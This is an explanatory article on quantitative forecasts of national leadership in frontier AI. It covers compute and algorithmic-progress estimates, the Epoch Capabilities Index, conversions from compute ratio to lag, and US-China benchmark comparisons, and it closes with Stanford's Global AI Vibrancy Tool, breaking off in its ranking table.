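# Quantitative models of which countries will lead in frontier AI

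## What these models predict and the quantities they use

Quantitative models of national AI leadership estimate which country will have the most capable general-purpose AI models at some future date, and by how many months it will lead. They start from quantities that can be counted or roughly estimated, such as chips, researchers, money and electricity, and turn these into a forecast with a trend line, a weighted index, an equation or a simulation. The forecasts matter to governments, for example in judging export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to certain countries. These controls assume that a country with fewer chips ends up with weaker models, and their value depends on how long they delay that country's progress.

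Most of this work compares the United States with China. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models and chips, credited American developers with every frontier model since 2023 and estimated that Chinese models were seven months behind on average. A frontier model here means one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Usage varies, and in its model database Epoch AI reserves the term for models in the top five by training compute at release. Forecasters who use that definition assume a link between compute and capability that they need to test.

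### The inputs

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train one model. Developers seldom publish it, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI demonstrates two methods on Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023. The first method uses the hardware and training time. Meta used 1,720,320 chip-hours, and each chip can do about 312 trillion operations a second. At an assumed 40% of that peak speed, the total is 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The second method multiplies the model's 70 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the 2 trillion tokens (word fragments) in its training data, then by six operations per parameter per token, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The two results differ by less than a tenth. For recent models, most of the inputs to these calculations are secret. Epoch AI labels its estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 as speculative and gives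 no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

A country's total compute stock is all the AI chips at its disposal, regardless of how they are used. Because the stock includes many chip designs, analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the chips designed with Google, at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, and the growth of compute capacity at 2.6× in a year. The training compute of frontier language models has grown by about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×, according to Epoch AI. These figures cover different periods, but training compute can grow faster than the stock because developers have also used more chips for a single model and trained for longer (Epoch AI, 2026). A compute ratio, meaning one country's or laboratory's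 computing power divided by another's, is therefore hard to use unless it is clear whether it compares chips in stock or operations in a training run.

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same capability with less compute. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's needed, the gain is 3×. Effective compute, the main quantity used below, is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used with it. Training compute already reflects the amount of data (the 2 trillion tokens above), and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data quality among the gains in methods. A model that includes both training compute and algorithmic progress therefore leaves little for a separate data term to explain.

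Research labour is the number of people looking for better methods, or the hours they work, sometimes weighted by skill. It is the most poorly measured input, since a head count gives the same weight to a new graduate and the inventor of a new architecture. Money is easier to count but harder to interpret. The Next Web (2026) reported private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China for the previous year, a ratio of 23 to 1, but these figures exclude state spending. Epoch estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has risen by 3.5× a year.

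Power, the last input, limits how many chips can run. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, according to Time, but a shortage of chips currently holds its developers back. Spare electricity is of little use without chips to run, so a model that adds up its inputs can mislead by letting plentiful power make up for missing chips. A model that includes money, chips and researchers as separate inputs may also count the same dollar twice, because money buys the chips and pays the researchers.

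### The outputs, and how one score covers many tests

These models predict a capability score, a lag in months or a rank. The lag and rank are based on the score, which much of the literature takes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a mark at the end. Any single one has a short life, because early models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near 100%. The ECI gets round this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and relates them by

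expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When C equals D, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%, so a benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes with capability around that point. In Epoch's example, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Getting from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI is better for comparing models near 145 but nearly useless for models far from it.

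The method estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce the observed scores on the 41 benchmarks listed in Epoch AI's *Overview*. Old and new models can be compared because the sets of benchmarks they took overlap. If model A took an easy test and a medium one, and model B took the medium one and a hard one, the medium test links the two models even though A never took the hard one. The fit doesn't use a model's release date, developer or training compute, so forecasters can treat a trend in ECI over time, or a relation between ECI and compute, as a finding rather than something built into the method.

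The data determine only the models' relative positions, so Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. These values are arbitrary, so percentage differences between scores are meaningless. A model at 145 is 3% below GPT-5, but if Epoch had chosen 30 and 50 instead, the same model would score 45 and be 10% below. Changing the scale this way multiplies all point differences by the same constant at most, and it leaves a lag in months unchanged. This is a good reason to measure gaps in months rather than in percentages, such as the 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models that The Next Web reported on another measure.

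Ranks are even cruder, because a single release can change which country is first while barely changing the distance between countries. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, found the top ten models so close together that their laboratories were probably only months apart. Ranks are more informative further down the list. In Epoch AI's scores from around the end of 2025, the best French model, Mistral Medium 3, scored 134.9, while OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, scored 146.8.

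A single capability score doesn't show how a model's performance varies by task. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability implied and worse on one that involves images. They also warn that their collection of benchmarks leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Scores also change when Epoch updates its data. In one update, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 144.6 to 146.5 with no change to the model. GPT-5.2's score rose by nearly as much, so the gap between them changed less than either score.

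### Looking back and looking forward

Suppose the leader's best model scores 150 today, the follower's best scores 142, and the leader has been gaining 16 points a year. The follower's backward-looking lag, meaning how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability, is six months. If the follower now gains 12 points a year, its forward-looking lag, meaning how long it will take to reach the leader's current score of 150, is eight months. If it gained 24 points a year instead, the forward-looking lag would be four months, but the backward-looking lag would still be six because it depends only on past scores.

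Neither number is the time the follower needs to catch up, because the leader keeps improving while the follower climbs to 150. An eight-point gap would take a year to close if the follower gained 24 points a year and the leader gained 16, and it would never close if the follower gained only 12.

The lag measured by looking back can differ widely from the lag forecast by looking forward, even for the same pair of countries. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) used one set of trend lines and got about 6 months looking back and 11 looking forward. Part of that difference comes from the starting date. The 11 months are counted from the American model's release in April 2026, and the forecast falls to under eight months if counted from July, when the Chinese model in the comparison came out.

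Measuring the lag requires a convention because scores jump from one release to the next, and the leader may never have had a model with exactly the follower's score. For each day, Epoch takes the follower's best score and counts the time since the leader's best score was last no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag therefore grows by a day each day without a new Chinese record, then drops suddenly when one arrives. Scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's record-setting models and measure the distance between the lines. This removes the steady growth and sudden drops, but it may also hide a real break in the trend.

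### From a compute ratio to a lag

Under simple assumptions a ratio of computing power converts directly into months. The conversion needs two quantities:

- G is the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year.
- R is the compute ratio, the leader's compute divided by the follower's.

If both sides use the same methods, R is also the ratio of their effective compute. Call the leader's effective compute today E. The follower then has E / R. The leader itself had E / G a year ago, E / G² two years ago and, in general, E / G^τ at a time τ years ago. The lag is the τ at which these amounts are equal:

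E / G^τ = E / R, so G^τ = R, and therefore τ = ln R / ln G

The lag is the number of years it takes to grow by a factor of R at rate G. When R equals G, the lag is one year.

If a leader has ten times the follower's compute, and compute grows by 5× a year and methods by 3×, then G is 15 and τ = 2.30 / 2.71 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. The lag is this short because the frontier moves so fast. It also depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, so doubling the ratio to 20 adds only three months.

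The formula doesn't include a capability score, and under Ho and colleagues' model it doesn't need one. They model capability as k ln F + b, where F is training compute, b is the quality of the methods and k is a constant. If the leader and follower have equally good methods, the follower is k ln R behind and the leader gains k ln G a year, where R is the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's and G is the factor by which the leader's compute grows each year. Dividing the gap by the annual gain cancels k and gives a lag of ln R / ln G years.

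It comes back through the estimate of G. To separate methods from compute, Ho and colleagues measured k within families of models that share one training recipe, then attributed the rest of the frontier's progress to methods. They had three suitable families, all from Meta's Llama series, and got a central gain from methods of about 6× a year with a range from 1× to 50×. The 3× of the worked example sits towards the cautious end. With compute growing at 5× a year throughout, the lag comes out as follows:

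| Yearly gain from methods | G | Lag at R = 5 | Lag at R = 10 | Lag at R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 5 | 12 months | 17 months | 22 months |
| 3× | 15 | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 6× | 30 | 6 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| 50× | 250 | 3 months | 5 months | 7 months |

Uncertainty about the speed of algorithmic progress thus shifts the answer by more than a fourfold change in the compute ratio does.

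The formula's assumption that the leader and follower have equally efficient methods is the one that most favors the follower. If the follower's methods are half as efficient, the ratio of effective compute is 20 and the lag is 13 months. How far the follower's methods fall behind depends on spillover, which is anything the follower gains from the leader's work, through papers, staff moves or the outputs of the leader's models. Ho and colleagues raise the possibility that improvements in method save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, in which case a follower with less compute would gain less from the same methods.

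The two lags are equal when R is constant. If the follower's effective compute grows 10× a year and the leader's grows 15×, the backward-looking lag today is still 10 months, but the forward-looking lag is 12 months and the gap keeps widening. G also has to be steady, because if growth slows at the frontier, the same tenfold ratio gradually corresponds to a longer delay.

The formula also assumes that the follower turns its chips into models the way the leader does. A national stock of chips spread over a dozen rival laboratories will not produce as large a training run as the same stock in one place, so the ratio of two countries' stocks can understate the ratio of their largest training runs. The formula also treats capability as a function of effective compute alone. It does not account for distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model) or for a developer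 that does not release its best model and so looks weaker on public tests than it is.

### Whose model is it?

All the figures so far depend on assigning each model to a country. Epoch assigns a model to the country or countries of the organisation that developed it. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) draws on Epoch's data but uses the location of the authors' primary organisation. The two methods give the same result for most models.

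Google DeepMind is hard to assign to one country because it is based in London but has been owned by Google, an American company, since 2014. Epoch has listed DeepMind's early language models, Gopher and Chinchilla, under the United Kingdom alone. It listed the Gemini models under both the United Kingdom and the United States in the data for its comparison of the United States and China, but by May 2026 it listed them under the United States alone. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had the highest score in Epoch's index at about the end of that year, so assigning models by the laboratory's location would have ranked the United Kingdom first. Epoch's statement that every frontier model since 2023 is American is true only if Gemini counts as American.

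A laboratory's ownership is the better guide to who can direct its chips and budget, but its location may be the better guide to where the skilled people are. Fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model, also makes it harder to assign a model to one country. Epoch lists Stable Beluga 2 under the United Kingdom because its developer, Stability AI, is based in London, but the model is a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2. It scores three points more than Llama 2, and hardly any of its capability comes from British compute.

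If a Chinese laboratory trains a model on chips it rents in a third country, the model is Chinese by the developer's address, but an estimate of computing power based on data centre location assigns the chips to the host country. The conversion formula then gives the wrong lag because it uses compute figures that leave out the rented chips. If the United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10 on its own soil, the formula predicts a lag of 10 months at G = 15. If Chinese laboratories rent another 10 units abroad, the ratio that applies to their models is 5 and the lag is 7 months. If those 10 units belong to American companies and are already included in the American 100, the ratio falls to 90 against 20, and the lag to a little under 7 months. An analyst who overlooked the rented chips would see Chinese models arrive three months earlier than predicted and might well attribute this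 to better methods.

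## Measuring the gap from test scores and extending the trend

The simplest way to forecast which country will lead is to plot the best test scores of each country's AI models over time, fit a line or curve, and extend it. This method uses public scores rather than data on chips, researchers or money, so anyone can check it. But the forecaster has to assume that whatever drove past progress in both countries will continue at the same pace.

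Even the present gap is hard to measure. Estimates made in 2026 of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from about six weeks to eight months. Much of that spread comes from the choice of tests.

### Epoch AI's lag of seven months

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have lagged US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Epoch excluded the first record-holder on each side, Meta's LLaMA-65B and the Chinese Baichuan1-7B, because neither was likely at the true frontier.

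The lag on any one day can depend on small differences in score. In the data Epoch used for that comparison, the best Chinese models scored about 145.3 at the end of 2025, while OpenAI's o3 had raised the American record to 146.8 in April. Epoch treats scores within one point as equal, so o3 counts as better, and the lag on 31 December, counted from o3, is eight and a half months. In Epoch's scores of May 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 has risen to 146.5 and o3 to 147.3. The two now count as equal, so the lag for the same day is shorter because it is counted from the next American record after o3.

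The same rule gives a rough update for 2026. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had set an American record more than a point higher in November, so K2.6 was five months behind at release. If no other Chinese model had beaten K2.6 before Moonshot's next release on 16 July, the lag would have grown to almost eight months by then and averaged about six and a half over the period. A five-month lag at release is therefore consistent with a yearly average of six or seven months.

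Epoch AI's more recent work compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. This is close to comparing China with the United States, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch found that the best open model was four months behind on average from January to late May 2026. This figure uses a lenient rule, under which Epoch re-estimates the index many times on resampled benchmark scores and counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. Requiring an outright higher score raises the lag to six months.

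The average gap, 8 points, supports the longer figure. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 8 points equals just under seven months of progress. Four months is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data than to a best estimate.

The figure of six to seven months that circulated in the autumn of 2026 applies only to cybersecurity. It comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which used a version of Epoch's index built from cybersecurity tests. The best open model on that index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* presented this as a gap "in intelligence" generally. The article also raised the possibility of a nine-month gap if Chinese developers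 lose access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models, but it gave no calculation for that number.

### Kimi K3 on two indices

Moonshot's July release, Kimi K3, was the largest open-weight model to date, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks of its own choosing. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work (multi-step tasks that a model carries out with tools). None of the 35 tested cybersecurity, biology or long documents.

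Scaling01 measured K3's lag on two broader scales, the ECI and the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of far fewer tests than the ECI uses. K3 scored 57 on it, on a par with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). Epoch had not yet published an ECI for K3, so scaling01 first predicted one from its Intelligence Index score. The Intelligence Index runs from 0 to 100 and the ECI has no limits, so the conversion uses the logit, ln(A / (100 − A)), where A is the Intelligence Index score. The logit stretches the scale near both ends. This cut the average error by 37% compared with a straight-line conversion and gave K3 a predicted ECI of 158.3.

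Once results on individual benchmarks were available from Epoch and Moonshot, scaling01 could calculate K3's ECI directly. It was 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That is 2.8 points below the prediction, a difference of more than two months of progress at the frontier. K3 therefore does better on the Artificial Analysis index than its ECI suggests. It was weak in mathematics, for instance. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

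| | ECI | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| K3's score | 155.5 (preliminary) | 57 |
| Lag by nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Lag by trend lines | 6.1 months | 2.9 months |
| Chinese models overtake | never | late 2027 |

The lags by nearest models count the days between K3's release and the releases of the models that scored closest to it. On the ECI, scaling01 placed K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. On the other index, the nearest models were Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, launched 49 and 37 days before K3. Epoch's one-point rule, applied to scaling01's estimate and Epoch's May scores, gives a lag of 4.8 months. That figure is imprecise because the date depends on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored only a tenth of a point over the threshold, and the interval around K3's score is more than four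 points wide.

The trend lines give longer lags because one strong release moves them only a little. This seems to matter less than it might for the ECI. *On Kimi K3*, by thezvi, reports that Kimi K3's preliminary score lies exactly on the Chinese trend line, so there is no jump for the line to smooth out.

Extended forward, scaling01's trend line for Chinese models reaches 161 on 7 March 2027. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, has an estimated score of 161, so the forward-looking lag is 11 months, with a 90% band of 8.7 to 14.4 months. The band leaves out the uncertainty in the 161 itself, which was converted from Anthropic's own variant of the index and has an interval of 158 to 166. If Chinese models gain about 12 points a year, each point of error in that score moves the date by about a month.

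Scaling01 also fitted separate lines to individual laboratories. On those lines, Moonshot and Z.ai would both reach 161 in the last days of December 2026, after 8.6 and 8.8 months. But these two were singled out because their scores have risen fastest among the Chinese laboratories, and selecting laboratories that way tends to overstate how quickly their scores will keep rising.

### Why the two forecasts disagree

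For the Artificial Analysis index scaling01 used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens as it approaches 100:

A(t) = 100 / (1 + e^(−s(t − m)))

Here m is the date at which the curve passes 50 and s is its steepness. Taking the logit of both sides gives

ln(A / (100 − A)) = s(t − m)

which is a straight line in time. Both forecasts therefore come down to comparing two straight lines, one per country, and the follower overtakes only if its line is steeper. So the S-shape alone doesn't produce the Chinese overtaking in 2027. Scaling01 checked this, and the leading Chinese laboratories still reached higher rates of progress after the logit had removed the compression near the top.

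The difference comes mostly from what the two indices measure. Artificial Analysis chooses the weights in its index and gives 58% to agentic tasks and short coding problems. Developers can train for these skills directly, and Chinese laboratories have progressed fastest on them. The ECI covers a wider range of tests, including hard mathematics, and estimates from the data how much each test reveals about a model. Scaling01 concludes that Chinese models are catching up only in particular domains, and names distillation as one of several likely causes.

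That reading is reasonable, but the "never" in the ECI forecast is less certain than it sounds. In Epoch's May scores, supplemented by scaling01's figures for the newest models, the Chinese record rose from 142.2 in May 2025, with an updated DeepSeek-R1, to 155.5 with K3, or 11.8 points a year. The American record rose from 147.3 with o3 in April 2025 to 160 with Fable 5 in June 2026, or 11.1 points a year. By this measure China is gaining slightly. If the American series ends with Mythos Preview instead, the American rate is 14.1 points a year and China falls further behind. Scaling01's regressions use all the record-setting models, and are steadier than rates calculated from two endpoints. The trend lines for individual laboratories also show no overtaking when Mythos is left out. Still, the two countries' rates are close enough that a few releases could change which is improving faster.

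A third extension shows that a small change in slope can greatly change the result. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* summarises a September 2026 report on open models by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. The report uses measurements by METR, a research non-profit that rates models by the length, in human working time, of the tasks they complete in half of attempts. Mozilla estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.

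Open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months. Closed models double every 5.5 months, so that lag is 4.4 / 5.5 = 0.8 doublings. Open models double every 3.9 months, so they gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5 = 0.075 doublings a month. At those rates, they would catch up after about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. But scaling01 puts the doubling time for AI models in software work at about four months. If closed models double that fast and the starting lag is still 4.4 months, catching up would take about 14 years. Mozilla also has a stake in the result, since it advocates open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

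### What later scores did to the forecasts

K3 fell from third place on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Its rank dropped because American developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI) released several higher-ranking models in those two months, not because K3 itself got worse.

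Artificial Analysis also changed the tests in its index. Version 4.3 has ten, including the firm's own AA-Briefcase. On this version, Claude Opus 5 scores 51 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scores 39, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2*. Later in the year, Tom's Hardware gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47, a gap of 18 points. In Mozilla's data, which stop at the start of September and use the previous version of the index, the best open model was three points behind.

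Some of the widening comes from the new tests. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models do slightly worse on the added ones, such as a measure of how often a model makes things up. The rest comes from American releases, and the two effects can't be separated precisely. The forecast of an overtaking in 2027 was a poor guide to the months that followed, and the overtaking itself is hard to check because the index no longer exists in the form the forecast used.

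The ECI, which can add new tests while keeping the same scale, has so far not shown that China is about to overtake the US. In a later article, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, writes that the index consistently shows China "nowhere close to catching up" in general capability. Scaling01's forecast can be properly tested in the first half of 2027. If no Chinese model has reached 161 by mid-June, the result will fall outside the forecast's 90% band.

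### Public tests, private tests and government tests

Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark by training it on similar tasks, or even on the published questions. A private benchmark, whose questions stay secret, makes this much harder. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and that its estimate of the gap may therefore be too small.

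The measured gap can vary widely for a single model, such as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that it scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, in a comparison that gave every model the same software tools. Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 in April, so the lag on that test was about two months. The UK AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 on its cyber ranges, simulated networks for a model to attack, and allowed models up to 100 million tokens. According to scaling01, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on those ranges. That is a lag of six to seven months, which agrees with Barry's estimate for GLM-5.2's successor.

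The longer lag in cyber skills may reflect limits on copying as much as any tuning to public tests. American developers block many requests about cyberattacks, so followers have less to copy in this field than in ordinary coding.

AA-Briefcase is a counterexample to the rule that Chinese models do worse on private tests. It tests office work across thousands of input files, and all its data are secret. Artificial Analysis gave K3 1,543 points, second to Fable 5 with 1,574. If the scores follow the usual Elo formula from chess, a model that leads by d points wins a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of direct comparisons, so Fable 5 would beat K3 in about 54% of them. However, K3 needed nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

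In May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released in April. According to the Russian business outlet Инк, NIST found the model about eight months behind the American frontier across the capabilities tested. OpenAI had released GPT-5 eight months before V4, in August 2025. Kimi K2.6, released the same month as V4, was five months behind by Epoch's rule. Differences between the tests probably explain part of the gap between the two estimates, though the models may also differ in strength. NIST also found V4 cheaper to use than OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

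NIST's evaluation relied partly on tests that outsiders cannot run. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* suggested that DeepSeek may have tuned its model to public benchmarks, leaving it weaker on unfamiliar tasks, or that the American government may have found American models best on benchmarks that only it can run. The commenter would not have been surprised if a Chinese evaluation had reached the opposite conclusion.

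The objection is fair, because keeping questions secret prevents outside checking as well as tuning. The best available remedy is to compare separate evaluators, and here they only partly agree. The British results and Barry's also suggest a lag of more than half a year, but both cover cybersecurity. K3's near-tie on AA-Briefcase suggests a smaller one. Eight months is a believable estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag in general capability, but it is a weak basis for a claim about China's best model.

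### Gaps in percent

Some of the most quoted figures give the gap as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better. Arena ratings follow the same kind of formula as chess ratings. At ratings of about 1,500, a 2.7% lead is 40 points, which means that users prefer the stronger model's answer in 56% of votes. That win rate is meaningful, but the 2.7% is uninformative because the scale's zero is as arbitrary as the ECI's. The State of AI Report notes that Chinese models have reached Arena's top five but that none has taken and held first place.

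Using a different test, LiveBench, Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed by only 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's model. LiveBench has a true zero, so a percentage gap is meaningful. But scores can't exceed 100, so the gap in points has to shrink as both countries' models approach that ceiling, however many months separate them. The gap looks larger when measured by the points each model lost. DeepSeek's lost 18.9 points, 14% more than the 16.6 that Anthropic's lost.

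This kind of convergence has misled observers before. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on the measure SemiAnalysis uses. But OpenAI had already released o1-preview, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to SemiAnalysis, these models changed which benchmarks mattered and reopened the gap. Extending the trend in the old scores would not have predicted this change.

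### Release dates and models held back

Every lag in months depends on the dates an analyst assigns to the models. Mythos Preview has at least two possible dates, because Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but gave its staff access to a version on 24 February. Counting from February instead of April increases scaling01's forward-looking lag from 11 months to more than 12. Fable 5, which scaling01 takes to be a smaller model distilled from Mythos, came out on 9 June with an ECI of 160. The lag behind Fable 5 is about eight months, again assuming that Chinese models gain 12 points a year.

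The backward-looking lag depends less on such choices. K3 scores so far below Mythos that its lag is the same whether or not Mythos counts as released. But the gap between releases can differ from the gap between laboratories, because developers may hold their models for different lengths of time before release. If OpenAI had finished GPT-5.3-Codex three months before releasing it, and Moonshot had finished K3 one month before releasing it, the gap between the laboratories would be two months longer than the gap between the releases. Scaling01 believes that American developers test more thoroughly for safety and that this could add about a month to the true gap.

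The holding time can also change. Scaling01 suspected in July that K3 looked so close to the frontier partly because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back stronger models they had already trained. K3's fall from third place to ninth within two months is consistent with that, although it doesn't show when those models were finished. If American developers start holding finished models longer, for safety testing or by agreement, Chinese models will seem to catch up on public scores even if neither country's developers have changed pace.

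## Ranking countries with a composite index: Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool

A composite index describes the conditions behind a country's AI models, whereas test scores show what the models can do. Its makers collect many indicators, such as investment, patents and supercomputers, put them on a common scale, weight them and add them into one score per country. The Global AI Vibrancy Tool, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), does this for 36 countries. HAI uses "vibrancy" to mean the level of activity, development and impact of AI in a country, which is much broader than having the best models.

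### From 42 indicators to one score

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej et al., 2024) describes the full method for the edition covering 2023, which sorts 42 indicators into eight groups called pillars.

| Pillar | Indicators | Share of final score | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 13 | 28.6% | papers, citations, patents, notable models |
| Economy | 10 | 22.9% | private investment, new companies, hiring |
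| Infrastructure | 4 | 17.1% | supercomputers, chip exports, internet speed |
| Policy and governance | 3 | 11.4% | national AI strategy, laws passed |
| Responsible AI | 6 | 5.7% | conference submissions on the subject |
| Education | 2 | 5.7% | AI degree programmes in English |
| Public opinion | 3 | 5.7% | volume and tone of social media posts |
| Diversity | 1 | 2.9% | balance of women and men in AI work |

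The calculation scales each indicator, averages the indicators within each pillar, and then averages the pillars:

x = 100 × (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

p = Σ(w × x) / Σw

V = Σ(W × p) / ΣW

Here r is a country's raw value on an indicator, and r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest values among all countries. The scaled value x runs from 0 for the lowest country to 100 for the highest. The pillar score p uses the indicator weights w, and the final score V uses the pillar weights W. Both sets of weights run from 0 to 10.

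In 2023, private AI investment was $67.22 billion in the United States and $7.76 billion in China. If the lowest country had almost none, the United States scores 100 on this indicator and China about 12. American developers produced 61 notable models that year and Chinese developers 15, which gives China a score of about 25. China granted nearly three times as many patents as the United States, so it scores higher on that indicator.

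This scaling makes every score relative to the best and worst performers. On the 2025 figures given earlier, Chinese private investment grew by 60% but American investment more than quadrupled, so China's score on that indicator would fall from 12 to about 4. Relative scoring is defensible in an index of who leads, but it means a country can lose points while its AI industry is growing fast.

An indicator's weight in the final score is its share of its pillar multiplied by the pillar's share of the total. Notable models count for 3.7%, and so does median internet speed. Having a national AI strategy, a yes-or-no indicator, counts for 4.4%, so a country gains more points by publishing a strategy than by going from the fewest notable models to the most.

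Four senior members of the Stanford team each assigned these weights by judgement, and the tool uses the median. The weights reflect data quality as well as importance. The team considered education and responsible AI relatively important but gave each pillar a weight of only 2, partly because the data covered some countries poorly. Infrastructure got 6 because data on things such as data centres were missing. Three indicators with data for fewer than 40% of countries got a weight of zero, so only 39 of the 42 indicators affect the result.

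When a country lacks data for an indicator, the tool uses the median of all countries. Several LinkedIn indicators of hiring and skills covered only 69% of countries in 2023, so about 11 of the 36 were assigned the median on those indicators.

### When the weights decide the winner

Suppose an index has three inputs, and country A is strong in compute while country B is stronger in everything else.

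| | Compute | Talent | Adoption | Equal weights | Weights of 60, 20 and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 40 | 30 | 53 | 68 |
| Country B | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 56 |

B wins with equal weights, and A wins when compute counts for 60%. If talent and adoption split the remaining weight equally, A overtakes B when the weight on compute passes 43%. An analyst who says A leads has to justify a compute weight above 43%, and the index contains no evidence for such a weight.

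Fattorini and colleagues mention some alternatives to setting the weights by expert judgement. Equal weights are simple, but choosing them is also a judgement. Principal component analysis derives weights from how the indicators vary together, not from whether they matter for AI. Regression comes closest to what a forecaster needs because it can estimate how strongly each input is associated with an outcome, but the analyst has to choose that outcome, such as a capability score.

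The American lead in the real index depends less on the choice of weights than A's does. The United States scored 70.06 for 2023 and China 40.17, and the United States also came first in all three sub-indices: innovation, economic competitiveness, and policy and public engagement. China would come first only if the weights were heavily concentrated on its strengths, such as patents and publications. Further down, the order depends much more on which indicators the index includes. Luxembourg came within a point of China on economic competitiveness, and Belgium came third on policy.

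### The latest ranking

The current edition, Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues' *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (2025), covers data through 2024. In its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI promised an update by the end of 2026. According to AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index*, the 2025 edition cut the indicators used for scoring from 42 to 23 and merged education, workforce and diversity into one talent pillar, leaving seven pillars.

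| Rank | 2023, from the 2024 edition | 2024, from the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States, 70.1 | United States, 78.6 |
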